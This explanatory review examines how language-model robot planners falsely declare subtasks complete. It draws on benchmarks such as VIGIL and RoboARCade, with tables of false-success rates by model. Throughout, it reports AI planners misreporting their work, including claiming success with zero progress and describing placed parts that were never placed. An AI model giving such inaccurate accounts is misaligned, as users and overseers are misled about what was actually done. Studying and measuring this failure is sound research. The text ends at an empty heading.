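# When language-model robot planners wrongly declare subtasks finished

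## How a robot planner comes to call a subtask done

Language models increasingly direct robots through jobs with many steps. A model in this role, called the planner, splits the job into subtasks, has the robot carry out each one, and decides when to move on. The planner is often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text and answers in text. Each subtask has its own condition for being finished, such as "the cup is on the shelf", and planners often treat that condition as met when it is not. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on a real robot arm in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to stand up dominoes so that the falling chain would reach a toy. Its program set down three dominoes without checking the spacing between them, and the agent wrongly declared the task complete.

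How a planner comes to call a subtask done depends on how it controls the robot and what it can observe after the robot moves.

### Three arrangements

Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboARCade*, sort current systems by what stands between the model and the motors.

A planner can give a short, plain-language command, such as "put the banana in the bowl", to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes this arrangement as two nested loops. In the outer loop, the planner reads the user's instruction and the stored observations and produces one command. In the inner loop, the VLA produces one motor action after another, with the command unchanged, until a termination condition β(o, t), a rule over the current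 observation o and the time t, becomes true. Control then returns to the planner.

A planner can also write programs. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model Python functions for taking pictures, computing positions and moving the arms, which it can combine using loops and branches. The model cannot intervene while a program runs, so the program checks the scene only if the model wrote a check into the code. In *RUIBench*, 54% of Claude Code's programs observed the scene again after an action, compared with 8% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But Codex's programs averaged only 0.9 actions each, so it still received new camera images after almost every movement.

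The model can also command the arm directly, one movement at a time, with no learned controller or program in between. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the model calls such as one that sets target joint angles and the number of time steps to run. The simulation pauses while the model generates its next call. Bai and colleagues keep the simulation running during that time, which is closer to what a real robot faces.

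The practical difference is how much the robot does between observations, which may be a few seconds of VLA motion, a whole program, or a single gripper movement.

### The loop

All three arrangements share a cycle of observing, choosing a subtask, executing it, judging the result, and moving on or retrying. In the cup and shelf example, the planner receives camera images and usually proprioception, the robot's readings of its own body, such as joint angles and gripper opening. It picks "put the cup on the shelf" as the next subtask, and the arm moves until it reaches its target or something stops it. Something must then judge whether the cup is on the shelf. If it is judged to be there, the planner moves to the next subtask. Otherwise, the planner can repeat the order, rephrase it, or try another way of doing it.

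*FEIJOA* (2026), a system for mobile robots that handle objects, keeps these stages separate. After every call, it adds the skill's status, the robot's state, new observations and a separate judge's verdict to its working record. The planner reads all of this before it chooses again. The plan changes only when the planner explicitly requests an update, so a subtask can remain in the plan after a failed attempt.

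Many systems have no such judging stage. Hu and colleagues, for example, prompt their planner to give a single command to execute now, but not to judge whether the last one worked. That judgement is then implicit in the choice of command, so a planner that next orders the robot to move the banana has in effect declared the cup finished.

### Where the verdict comes from

A planner often calls a subtask done simply because it believes the subtask is done. It bases that belief on camera images, its record of the commands it has given, and any sensor readings the interface passes on. This evidence can be limited. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated household agents one first-person colour image per step and no signal that an action had worked. Even with more information, a planner can stop too early because the scene looks right. In one *RobotWorld* episode,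 the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to bring a robot to a stove. The stove was visible and close, the robot seemed to touch the counter, and the model concluded that the robot had arrived. When prompted to continue, it repositioned the robot but soon decided again that no further motion was needed. It commanded zero velocity for the last 105 time steps, leaving the task unfinished.

A planner may also rely on a tool's return message to judge whether a subtask is done. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026), each robot skill sends back a short text such as "success", "failure" or an error trace, and the planner interprets it. The software that produces this message typically has access to data about the motion, such as whether the path was feasible, how many steps ran and whether the arm stalled. The feedback in *RobotWorld* lists completed steps and reported errors, which is enough to distinguish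 a rejected command from one that ran, but not to determine whether the object went where it should.

A timer measures only elapsed time, so it ends an attempt whether or not the robot has finished. In their standard set-up, Hu and colleagues return control to the planner after eight seconds. In a variant, the planner guesses in advance how long the robot will need for each command. Either way, unless something else checks the result, the planner must rely on its own judgment of whether the subtask is done.

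A success detector judges whether a subtask or task succeeded, separately from the planner's own claim. Hu and colleagues use a second VLM query that receives a sequence of images and the planner's command and must answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". In simulation it also receives privileged state, which is exact information from the simulator that a real robot would not have. The prompt defines success by contact. A picked-up object must touch the gripper and not the table, and an object put in a container must touch the container and no longer touch the gripper. On their real robot, the detector had no contact data. The detector's prompt also omits the user's original instruction, so the detector can correctly answer "yes" even if the planner ordered the wrong thing.

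Finally, a person can judge the outcome, as in the real-robot trials of *RUIBench*, where a human operator applied a written criterion after each episode. In simulation, a scoring program does this using object positions and contacts read directly from the simulator. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, notes that real robots must often estimate the same facts from noisy cameras and sensors, which is one reason so much of the measurement is done in simulation. In both *RUIBench* and *CodeActionBench*, the agent does not see the scorer's verdict. It ends an episode by calling a function that means "done", and the experimenters compare that call with what physically happened.

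### Executed is not achieved

A message that an action ran does not show that its goal was reached. Under the rules of Yang and colleagues' benchmark, neither a completed call nor the agent's statement counts as success. In two other experiments, a valid command ran without achieving its goal. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports a run in which a DeepSeek model cleaned a bar of soap and placed it in the bathtub. The placement call was valid and it executed, but it referred to the outer fixture when the task required the basin inside it, and the run met one of three goal conditions. In *HODAgent* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, the planner sent the robot towards a seat and the robot fell over on the way, though the log still contains a properly issued navigation command.

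An action-level check tests whether one movement worked, such as whether the grasp held. A task-level check tests whether the required end state exists. A robot can pass every action-level check and still fail the task if it grips an object firmly, carries it safely and releases it cleanly in the wrong place. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) makes the same distinction in the instructions for its outside judge, which say that a command or an agent's claim "is not visual proof", and that an action can achieve its own stated aim even if that aim was wrong for the task.

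Even a clear view of the final scene does not always settle a task-level check. One placement task in *RobotWorld* requires that a mug stand near the centre of the table, touch the table, and be free of the gripper. From some angles, a mug still held a few millimetres above the table would look the same. Other tasks depend on time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended an inverted-pendulum task with the tip only 2.45 cm off target, which would look like success in the last frame, but the final stable stretch had lasted 0.565 seconds and the task required a full second. The pendulum had also strayed outside its permitted range earlier.

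### Two ways to be wrong

A robot planner makes a false completion claim when it says a task or subtask is finished, or moves on as if it were, but the condition for completion is not met. Sharma and colleagues record a false claim when an agent ends the episode or starts the next subtask too early.

The opposite error is a missed completion, in which the condition holds but the planner does not detect this and carries on. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that switches on a lamp as asked and then keeps wandering about the house. If "positive" means "done", a false completion claim is a false positive and a missed completion is a false negative. Some papers on failure detection reverse these terms, using "positive" to mean that a failure occurred.

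Whether a planner keeps moving or stops does not by itself show whether it has wrongly declared a subtask finished. In a *RobotWorld* sweeping task, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, wrongly described the job as complete at step 861. It then issued 69 more commands, all of which only changed the height of an empty arm, and the blocks were still unswept when the episode ran out at step 1,000. In a mug-hanging task, Claude Opus 5.5 judged that its last 35 steps were too few to grasp and hang a mug, so it gave up and sent the arm home without claiming the task was done.

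Some experiments cannot show whether a planner would notice that it had reached the goal, because the simulator ends the episode as soon as the goal state appears. The mug-placement episode in *RobotWorld* ended this way, one step into a fifteen-step release. In *RUIBench*, an episode continues after the agent reaches the goal, so the agent has to recognise that it has finished.

### Four measures

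Published rates of false claims can differ widely for the same behaviour because they use different denominators. In an invented example, a planner succeeds in 70 of 100 episodes and claims success in all 70, but also claims success in 24 of the 30 episodes it fails. Its false claims are then 26% of all its claims (24 of 94) and 80% of its failed episodes (24 of 30).

The last column of the table supposes that the same planner gets harder tasks. It still claims success in every episode that succeeds and in 80% of those that fail, but now only 30 episodes succeed and 70 fail, so 56 of its 86 claims are false.

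| Measure | 70 of 100 succeed | 30 of 100 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| False claims as a share of all claims | 24/94 = 26% | 56/86 = 65% |
| False claims as a share of failed episodes | 24/30 = 80% | 56/70 = 80% |
| False claims as a share of all episodes | 24/100 = 24% | 56/100 = 56% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A user who wants to know how likely a robot's report of success is to be wrong needs the share of claims. The share of failed episodes comes closer to measuring the planner itself, since it is how often the planner misses a failure. The share of all episodes depends on both the planner's judgement and the difficulty of the tasks, and a planner can lower it just by getting better at moving objects.

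Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly. Here the planner judges all of its successes and about 20% of its failures correctly, so its balanced accuracy is about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for chance. Its plain accuracy in the easier setting would be 76%, but a planner that always said "done" would get 70%. Balanced accuracy would be 0.50 for that planner and for one that never said "done". A planner that never said "done" would also make no false claims, and the false-claim rate would not penalise it for missed completions.

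In *ICLWorld* (2026), which tests how agents learn from examples, GPT-6 Astra declared the task done in 24% of its failed robot runs and gave up in the other 76%. In *RoboARCade*, GPT-6 Astra's rate of false claims with the better of two interfaces is also 24%, but that is a share of all attempted subtasks, including those that succeeded. Only an unfinished subtask can be falsely declared done, so the *RoboARCade* rate must be higher than 24% as a share of failures.

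## VIGIL: scoring the final report separately from the work

Most robot benchmarks give a score of zero both to a planner that never reaches the goal and to one that reaches it without noticing. VIGIL, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, distinguishes between these cases. It has 1,000 episodes set in simulated houses. The planner is supposed to end each episode by reporting the current state, and a program checks the report against the simulator's hidden state.

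### What the planner sees and does

Chen and colleagues withheld any signal that an action had worked, because a planner that received such signals could report correctly just by repeating them. The planner sees only the current first-person image, and its only memory is a text record of the last 20 turns, which can include short notes it wrote. It has four commands: move or turn, look up or down, act on the object at a chosen pixel, and report.

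A report consists of a status and a brief justification. The status can be "success" or "fail", a label for an object's state ("on", "off", "open" or "closed"), or a fallback ("unsafe" or "invalid"). Reporting is the planner's only way to end an episode. Otherwise the episode continues until the planner runs out of steps or issues too many invalid commands. The instructions warn the planner not to report success "from visual plausibility alone".

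The episodes fall into eight families of 125 each. Four families each test one ability within 5 to 20 steps: clicking on a named object, getting within 1.5 metres of a visible one, finding one that is out of view, and telling whether an object is on or off, open or closed. The other four combine these abilities over 25 to 40 steps. The planner may have to walk up to a refrigerator and open it, search for an object before operating it, take something out of a container and put it elsewhere, or clear an obstacle first.

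### Two scores, and what their difference leaves out

VIGIL's first score, W, is the share of episodes that end with the goal achieved in the world. The second, B, is the share that end with the goal achieved and correctly reported. For a single episode:

- W = 1 if the final state satisfies the goal, and 0 otherwise.
- B = 1 if W = 1, the planner's last action is a report, and the report matches the final state. Otherwise B = 0.

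B can never exceed W. The difference W − B is the share of episodes in which the planner achieved the goal but did not correctly report it.

A planner can make many false completion claims and still have a small W − B, because W and B are both zero whenever the goal is not achieved, whatever the planner says. In the seven families where the right answer to a finished task is "success", a planner that ended every episode with "success" would have a difference of zero. Chen and colleagues tried this on their recorded episodes by replacing each model's final report with an automatic "success". For Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, this raised the number of correct episodes in those seven families from 154 to 160.

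B also gives no credit for reporting failure honestly. A planner that fails scores zero whether it reports "fail" or "success". W − B can only be small on hard tasks, where planners achieve few goals. Claude Sonnet 4 achieved none of the 250 goals that required either searching before an interaction or removing an obstacle, so its W − B on those two families is zero.

### Equal achievement, unequal scores

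The comparison that best isolates reporting is between Doubao-Seed-1.8, a closed model from ByteDance, and InternVL3.5-38B, an open-weight model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They achieved the goal about equally often, with W at 40.4% for Doubao and 39.9% for InternVL, but Doubao's B was 37.1% and InternVL's was 17.4%.

InternVL achieved the goal in 399 episodes but never reported in 201 of them, which accounts for most of its loss. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept issuing navigation commands. Two models with the same W can differ in B only through goals they achieved and then failed to report, or reported wrongly. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software agents, is wrong to attribute the 19.7 points partly to agents that reported completion without achieving the goal, since those episodes add nothing to either score.

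False claims should be counted separately. The table gives W and B for six of the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, along with two kinds of error calculated from their published counts.

| Model | W | B | False "success" reports in 1,000 episodes | As a share of episodes where the goal was not achieved | Achieved goals with no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 225 | 53% | 1% |
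| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 353 | 59% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 302 | 43% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 650 | 87% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 153 | 25% | 42% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 49 | 8% | 50% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and InternVL fail in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4 reported in 92% of all episodes, and its report was false in 69.9% of them. InternVL ran out of steps without reporting in 66.1% of episodes. Their B scores are less than four points apart, so a ranking by B alone would not show this difference.

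Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led on both scores, and its W − B of 1.3 points was the smallest of the ten. Only 24.6% of its episodes ended in a false report, mainly because it failed less often. Chen and colleagues give that low rate as one reason for describing its reporting as tied to the state of the world. But when Gemini did fail, it claimed success more than half the time, a higher share than GPT-5.4's. About a third of all its "success" reports were false, so a user who relied on them would have been misled far more often than the 1.3-point difference suggests.

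OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made false reports in 54.0% of episodes, but that figure overstates how often it claimed to have finished something it had not. Only 302 of the 540 false reports were false claims of "success". VIGIL counts any status that does not match the correct one as a false report, including "closed" for an open door. Chen and colleagues do not break down the other 238. At most 35 can come from the object-state tasks, because GPT-5.4 got 90 of those 125 episodes right. Many of the rest may be answers such as "open" in tasks that call for "success" or "fail", which the scoring rule also counts as false.

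Extended reasoning before each answer can reduce the number of achieved goals a model fails to report while increasing its false reports of success. The version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B with such reasoning achieved fewer goals than the version without it (W was 30.7% against 39.2%), but had a higher B, 26.4% against 18.9%. It left 21 achieved goals unreported, compared with 166, but made 260 false "success" reports, compared with 153. B increases when a model reports more of the goals it achieves, but false reports don't lower it.

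When a model correctly reported an achieved goal, it did so soon after the goal state first appeared, with average delays of 0.9 to 1.9 steps across the ten models. Missed completions were therefore rarely caused by the budget running out just before a planner would have reported.

### Reading an object's state

In Chen and colleagues' state verification tasks, the planner has to look at an object and report its state. It doesn't have to move anything, and the object is already in view when the episode starts. W here means only that the object's state is still observable at the end, which nine of the ten models achieved in more than 80% of episodes.

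The reports were still often wrong. GPT-5.4 had the object's state in view at the end of 92.8% of the episodes but scored a B of 72.0%. The corresponding figures were 86.4% and 55.2% for InternVL, and 73.6% and 45.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 92 episodes with the state observable and reported it correctly in 57 of them, or 62%, while guessing between two labels would get 50%. Gemini reported the state correctly in 113 of its 119 such episodes.

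In one of these episodes, the object was a closed microwave. Gemini and GPT-5.4 reported "closed". Doubao, starting from the same image, reported that the door was open. Claude Sonnet 4 did not recognise the microwave in front of it, turned left to look for one, moved forward, and reported "closed". This was correct but still counted as a false report, because the target microwave's state was no longer observable by then.

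VIGIL requires a report instead of a plain "stop" command because of this family. A planner that stops at the right moment but wrongly identifies the microwave as open would pass a benchmark that recorded only the stop. The family also rules out clumsy execution as the only source of false reports, since its tasks require almost no execution.

### Reporting success with no progress made

Few false "success" reports in VIGIL were near misses, such as a cup standing just outside the required area. The evaluator gives each step a progress value between 0 and 1, based on factors such as the distance to the target, whether the object has changed state, and whether the planner clicked on the right object. Across the ten models, 65% to 88% of false reports came when progress was exactly zero, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 88%, or about 570 episodes. False reports with progress above 0.75 were rare or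 absent.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations and say they cannot distinguish between them with their data. The planner may misjudge the scene and conclude that the task is done. Or it may use the report as its default way to end the episode, regardless of what it has seen.

Some details are relevant to the choice but don't settle it. A planner can act and still make zero progress if it clicks on the wrong object, believing it to be the right one. Its false report is then an honest misjudgment. The errors on object states also show that these models often misread what they see.

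Claude Sonnet 4 used an average of 6.8 steps per episode, while the budgets average 21.5. That looks like a habit of ending episodes early, though a planner that mistook the task for finished would also stop early. Such a habit would not by itself explain why the models reported "success" when "fail" would have ended the episode just as well. Most of them rarely reported "fail". Of Claude Sonnet 4's 923 reports, 211 earned a B and 699 were false, which leaves at most 13 correct reports of failure. The same subtraction gives at most 6 for Gemini. GPT-5.4 had up to 108, or about 15% of the episodes in which it missed the goal.

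Telling the explanations apart would take a different experiment, such as asking the planner midway through an episode whether the task is done, when its answer would not end the episode.

### Telling the planner when an action fails

Planners in VIGIL often get stuck trying to open things from too far away or repeatedly walking into furniture. This could use up the steps they need for checking and reporting, so poor movement might explain the reporting errors. To test this, Chen and colleagues reran the ten models with two extra signals after each action. "Too far" meant that the planner had tried to operate something more than 1.5 metres away, and "path blocked" meant that an obstacle had stopped it. A real robot could get similar information from proprioception and its motion controller. Both signals concern individual actions, and neither indicates whether the planner has achieved the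 goal.

The table shows the changes in percentage points for eight of the models.

| Model | W | B | False reports | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.3 | +12.1 | −0.1 | −15.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
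| MiMo-Embodied-7B | +3.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −7.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

The first four models gained a lot. They hit obstacles about half as often, achieved more goals, and reported the additional successes correctly. For Qwen3.6-27B, B rose by more than W, so it must also have begun to report successes that it would previously have left unreported. Blocked paths and failed reaches had been a large part of the problem for these four models.

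InternVL is the clearest case of the opposite. Its blocked moves fell from 11.9 to 7.4 per episode and it almost stopped repeating identical failed interactions, so it was using the signals. But it achieved no more goals and still ended about two thirds of its episodes without a report. GPT-5.4 improved slightly but still reported falsely in half of all episodes.

Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, by far the largest drop, yet B barely moved. The signals evidently kept the model from stopping so early, because its average episode grew from 6.8 to 10.8 steps. But it also bumped into obstacles more often and repeated more failed commands, and W rose by only 2.7 points, to about 28%. Since B cannot exceed W, B would have been low even with perfect reporting.

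Of the 23-point drop in premature claims, 8.5 points went to episodes with no report and 0.9 to correct reports of achieved goals. Chen and colleagues do not itemise the remaining 13.6. Some of these episodes may have ended because the planner issued too many invalid commands, and others with a truthful "fail", which B scores as zero. Chen and colleagues interpret the result as a shift from premature claims to no report, which clearly explains part of the drop. But if many of the remaining episodes ended in honest admissions of failure, the two signals made Claude Sonnet 4 considerably more truthful, and B does not show this.

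The experiment therefore suggests that telling planners when an action has failed helps those that get stuck, and can deter at least one model from claiming success too soon. But this feedback does not reliably teach planners to recognise when a task is finished.

### Limits

All the tests took place in one simulator, AI2-THOR, where the planner operates objects by clicking on them. Grasps never slip there and objects never end up slightly out of place, though both are common reasons for a subtask to fail on a real arm. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the rates carry over to physical robots or other control methods.

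VIGIL acknowledges that the compulsory report may itself produce some of the errors. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model trained for robotics, kept the object's state observable in 94.4% of the state-verification episodes but scored a B of zero, because it only answered "success" or "fail" and never used the labels the task required. Something similar may have happened to GPT-5.4 in the tasks that involve walking up to an object and operating it. It achieved 13 of those goals but got credit for only one. Since it left only four achieved goals unreported in the entire benchmark, it must have reported the wrong status for at least eight of the 13. Reporting "open" after opening a refrigerator would count as a wrong status, though few people would call it a false claim.

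The wording of the instructions had little effect on the overall scores. Chen and colleagues removed the two warnings against premature success claims and reran 20 open-weight configurations. B changed by at most 4.8 points in any of them. Scores within a single family changed much more. On state verification, Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 47.2% to 20.0% without the warnings, while Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 51.2% to 71.2%. The overall profiles are therefore fairly reliable, but the figures for a single family are less so. Neither this check nor a second set of repeat runs included the closed models, so the numbers for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Doubao come from one run each.

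VIGIL also tested models that are now older. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists 15 June 2026 as the retirement date of the Claude Sonnet 4 version in VIGIL, about a month after the benchmark appeared. Newer models do better in comparable tests, though not uniformly. In the benchmark by Lyu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra ended 90.7% of its attempts with a correct claim. It failed 20 of its 75 attempts, admitted failure in 14 of them and claimed success in three. Claude Opus 5 ended with a correct claim in 56.0% or 66.7% of attempts, depending on the software that ran it, and fell short partly because it often hit a limit before making any claim. These agents also received contact readings and messages about their motions, which VIGIL withholds, so the improvement over GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 may not be due to the models alone.

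Models from the second half of 2026 still wrongly declare tasks finished. Claude Opus 5.5 declared the task done in 56% of its failed robot runs in *ICLWorld*. Sharma and colleagues found false claims on 24% to 39% of attempted subtasks, and Bai and colleagues found that 22% to 26% of completion claims were false.

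## RoboARCade: false claims on subtasks within long tasks

In VIGIL, a false claim could come from misjudging the scene or from a habit of ending episodes. Sharma and colleagues at Stanford published the RoboARCade benchmark in November 2026. Each of its tasks has several subtasks, so it adds evidence from the middle of episodes.

### Long tasks and two interfaces

The benchmark has 22 simulated tasks for one or two robot arms. An episode averages 3,343 simulation steps, or nearly three minutes of robot time. That is about twelve times the average for LIBERO-Long, a widely used set of ten tasks. In one task, the robot has to start a PCR machine, which copies DNA. The subtasks are to place a plate precisely, close the lid, secure the latch and turn a knob. Other tasks include a shell game, building a pyramid of cups and assembling a stool. After the scene comes to rest, a program checks each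 subtask against the simulator's state. The planner can't see that state, the program's success criteria or its own grades.

The planner commands the arm directly through either of two interfaces. One supplies raw colour and depth images from several cameras, along with the camera positions and the gripper's pose. The planner replies with a shift or rotation, which the arm carries out at once. The other, Visual Interface Agent (VIA), is an interactive 3D view in a browser that merges images from several depth cameras into one model of the scene. The planner can change the viewpoint, place a virtual gripper at the target pose, and check that the arm can reach that pose before ordering the move.

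Sharma and colleagues ran each combination of model and interface on every task from the same five starting arrangements, for 110 episodes per combination. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 49.8% of subtasks with the 3D view and 48.3% with raw images. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 43.6% with the 3D view and 36.8% with raw images. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were tested only with the 3D view and completed 30.3% and 14.0%, respectively.

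### When moving on counts as a claim

An episode ends only when the planner calls a function to end it or the step or time budget runs out, even if the planner has already reached the goal. Under the instructions, the planner may retry as often as the budget allows but can declare the task complete only once, and it should check the scene first. A planner that stops early therefore gives up its remaining attempts without improving its score.

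Sharma and colleagues count a false claim when a planner stops or moves to another subtask before finishing the current one. Planners made false claims on 24% (Astra with the 3D view) to 39% (Opus 5) of the subtasks they attempted. These rates exclude subtasks that a planner never reached, and planners attempted only 62% to 82% of all subtasks.

Some of the false claims included detailed descriptions of results that did not exist. Astra ended one episode by reporting that a crossbar was seated over its peg and "stable after release", although it had never put the part in place. Fable made a similar false claim that a nut was lying flat around a peg.

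Astra's rate of false claims is higher when measured only against the subtasks it failed. About 40% of its attempted subtasks ended in a poor approach or an imprecise movement, and a few more in a misunderstanding of the scene. If Astra never went back and finished a subtask it had wrongly declared finished, it made false claims on a little over half of its failed subtasks. One caption in the paper's appendix instead describes the 24% as a share of failed subtasks, which would make false claims less than half as common, but the main text consistently uses attempted subtasks.

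### Endings and departures

The appendix also counts the two kinds of decision separately. The table shows these counts, with a last column calculated from them.

| Model and interface | Endings believed complete that were wrong | Departures that left a subtask undone | Verification accuracy | Wrong endings as a share of all 110 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 3D view | 15 of 24 (63%) | 58 of 77 (75%) | 27.7% | 14% |
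| Claude Opus 5, 3D view | 34 of 57 (60%) | 37 of 73 (51%) | 45.4% | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, raw images | 24 of 53 (45%) | 56 of 95 (59%) | 45.9% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 3D view | 26 of 64 (41%) | 24 of 75 (32%) | 64.0% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra, raw images | 25 of 66 (38%) | 70 of 118 (59%) | 48.4% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3D view | 20 of 60 (33%) | 50 of 105 (48%) | 57.6% | 18% |

These percentages are mostly higher than the 24% to 39% per attempted subtask because they cover only decisions that treat something as finished, while the per-subtask rate also includes subtasks on which the planner ran out of time without claiming anything. An ending concerns the whole task, so declaring success with one subtask unfinished counts as a wrong ending. A departure concerns one subtask involving a single named object, and an episode can contain many departures or none.

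Sol's ranking depends on whether wrong endings are measured by rate or by count. Of the endings it declared complete, 63% were wrong, the highest rate in the table. But it declared only 24 endings complete in 110 episodes, mostly because it ran out of budget first, so it also had the fewest wrong endings.

Verification accuracy is the share of endings and departures, taken together, that were correct. Both kinds of decision treat something as complete, and decisions to keep working are left out, so the figure is the share of completion claims that were true. It therefore also depends on how many subtasks the planner completes. The chance level is not 50%, so Sol's 27.7% is not necessarily worse than guessing.

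A planner may also leave a subtask without believing it is done. Sharma and colleagues exclude episodes that ran out of budget and those in which the planner admitted it could not finish, but they list no exclusion for a planner that knowingly sets a difficult object aside to return to later. Such a planner would count as wrong without believing anything false, so the 32% to 75% range may overstate how often planners thought an undone subtask was done.

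Some departures may not be claims at all, which weakens them as evidence on the question VIGIL left open. They would otherwise be good evidence, because the episode continues after a departure, so a habit of ending episodes cannot explain it. The descriptions of the crossbar and the nut are stronger evidence, since the planner gave a specific account of a finished result. They suggest that at least some false claims are real misjudgements.

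The table also shows that a model can be better at a task without being more reliable at reporting it. With the 3D view, Astra completed more subtasks than Fable, and a smaller share of its endings were wrong. Yet 48% of the times Astra left a subtask, the subtask was unfinished, compared with 32% for Fable.

### Knowing what to do, but not whether it worked

To test whether misunderstanding the scene could explain planners' false claims, Sharma and colleagues sorted failures by the earliest stage at which the planner went wrong: understanding the scene, choosing an approach, or carrying it out precisely. They provisionally chose between the last two using position and rotation errors. For example, a beam within 25 mm and 6° of its target but outside the 0.6 mm sideways tolerance counted as a failure of precision. A VLM or a person then checked the classification.

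Misunderstanding the scene was the final failure on only 2% to 6% of attempted subtasks. Even if planners had falsely claimed to finish every one of these, it could explain at most a quarter of the false claims. *AgentRoboCritic* similarly found that only 0.2% of GPT-6 Astra's failed actions on 12 benchmarks involved the wrong object, category or order. That figure is weaker support than it looks, because the judge did not count actions that carried out a mistaken aim.

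Poor vision could still cause false claims when the errors are small. "Understanding the scene" here means knowing which object to move and where it should go, which is easier than seeing that a part sits slightly outside its slot. The raw-image interface gives depth in steps of about 1.2 cm, far too coarse to confirm a fit to within 0.6 mm. Planners do sometimes notice small misses, as when Fable, using the 3D view, observed that its gripper was "3-4mm off-center". RoboARCade does not measure how often planners claimed success despite a clear view of their failure, a question that *RUIBench* addresses more directly.

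When planners notice that an attempt failed, trying again often helps. Astra with the 3D view completed 34% of subtasks on the first try, 43% within two tries and 50% after five or more. If a try failed for lack of precision, the next one succeeded 33% of the time. A planner that wrongly declares a subtask finished loses the chance to retry, although the failures it overlooks may be harder to correct than the ones it notices.

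### What the 3D view changed

The 3D view lowered the share of attempted subtasks falsely claimed as finished by 5 percentage points for Fable and 4 for Astra. Completed subtasks rose by 6.8 points for Fable but only 1.5 for Astra. Astra's false claims fell by more than its completed subtasks rose, so better manipulation alone probably does not explain that drop.

Planners inspected the scene much more with the 3D view. Fable made 7.0 tool calls per movement command, compared with 1.7 with raw images, and Astra made 3.0, compared with 1.3. The extra inspection may explain the improvement, but the instructions also differed. The guide to the 3D view recommends particular cameras for judging height, because from above an object resting on the table looks almost the same as one 5 cm over it. The much shorter guide to the raw-image interface has no such advice.

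The benefit of the 3D view is clearest in Fable's departures, where the share that left a subtask undone fell from 59% to 32%. The change in endings is less certain. Astra's share of wrong endings fell from 38% to 33%, a difference of roughly three episodes given about 60 endings per interface. The 3D view also raised the average cost of an episode from $33 to $56 for Fable and from $14 to $32 for Astra.

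### More successes, about as many false endings

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether GPT-6 Astra could learn from experience without changing the model. They chose five tasks that Astra had fully solved at least once and ran ten episodes of each under four conditions. In the first, Astra had no example. In the second, it first read the complete record of a successful episode, including images and tool calls. In the third, it received only advice that it had written from that record. In the fourth, it received a version of the advice that it had revised after reviewing ten graded attempts at the task.

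The demonstration raised the mean score from 53.5% to 73.0%, and the revised advice raised it to 72.0%. The number of episodes ending in a false claim hardly changed. The table's last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Condition | Mean score | Solved, of 50 | Ran out of budget | Ended in a false claim | False claims as a share of failures | False claims as a share of final claims |
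|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 53.5% | 19 | 19 | 12 | 39% | 39% |
| One demonstration | 73.0% | 32 | 6 | 12 | 67% | 27% |
| Written advice | 62.5% | 26 | 9 | 15 | 63% | 37% |
| Revised advice | 72.0% | 32 | 5 | 13 | 72% | 29% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that examples do not fix false claims, and the raw counts support this. When Astra wrote the revised advice, it could see which of its earlier attempts had failed, including any it had declared successful. Even so, 13 of the next 50 episodes ended in a false claim.

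The demonstration did make Astra's final reports more reliable, though. Astra declared success in 44 episodes with it and 31 without it. Twelve of these claims were false in each case, so the share of success claims that were false fell from 39% to 27%. False claims became a larger share of failures mainly because far fewer episodes ran out of budget.

Assembling the stool and setting up the PCR machine produced 36 of the 52 false endings across the four conditions, and the stool alone produced at least five in every ten episodes. Written advice did little to improve the success rate on either task. Sharma and colleagues report that precision errors persisted on two tasks requiring precise placement, apparently these two. This is consistent with the idea that planners have trouble telling a near miss from a proper fit, and a demonstration of the right procedure may not teach them to tell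 the two apart.

False claims did disappear on one further task. Astra had failed all five attempts to assemble a gamepad and made a false claim in two of them. After it wrote advice based on those failures, it succeeded in three of five new attempts and made no false claims. After a revision, it succeeded in all five. Five attempts per condition are too few to show that this approach works generally.

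### Similar errors in other experiments

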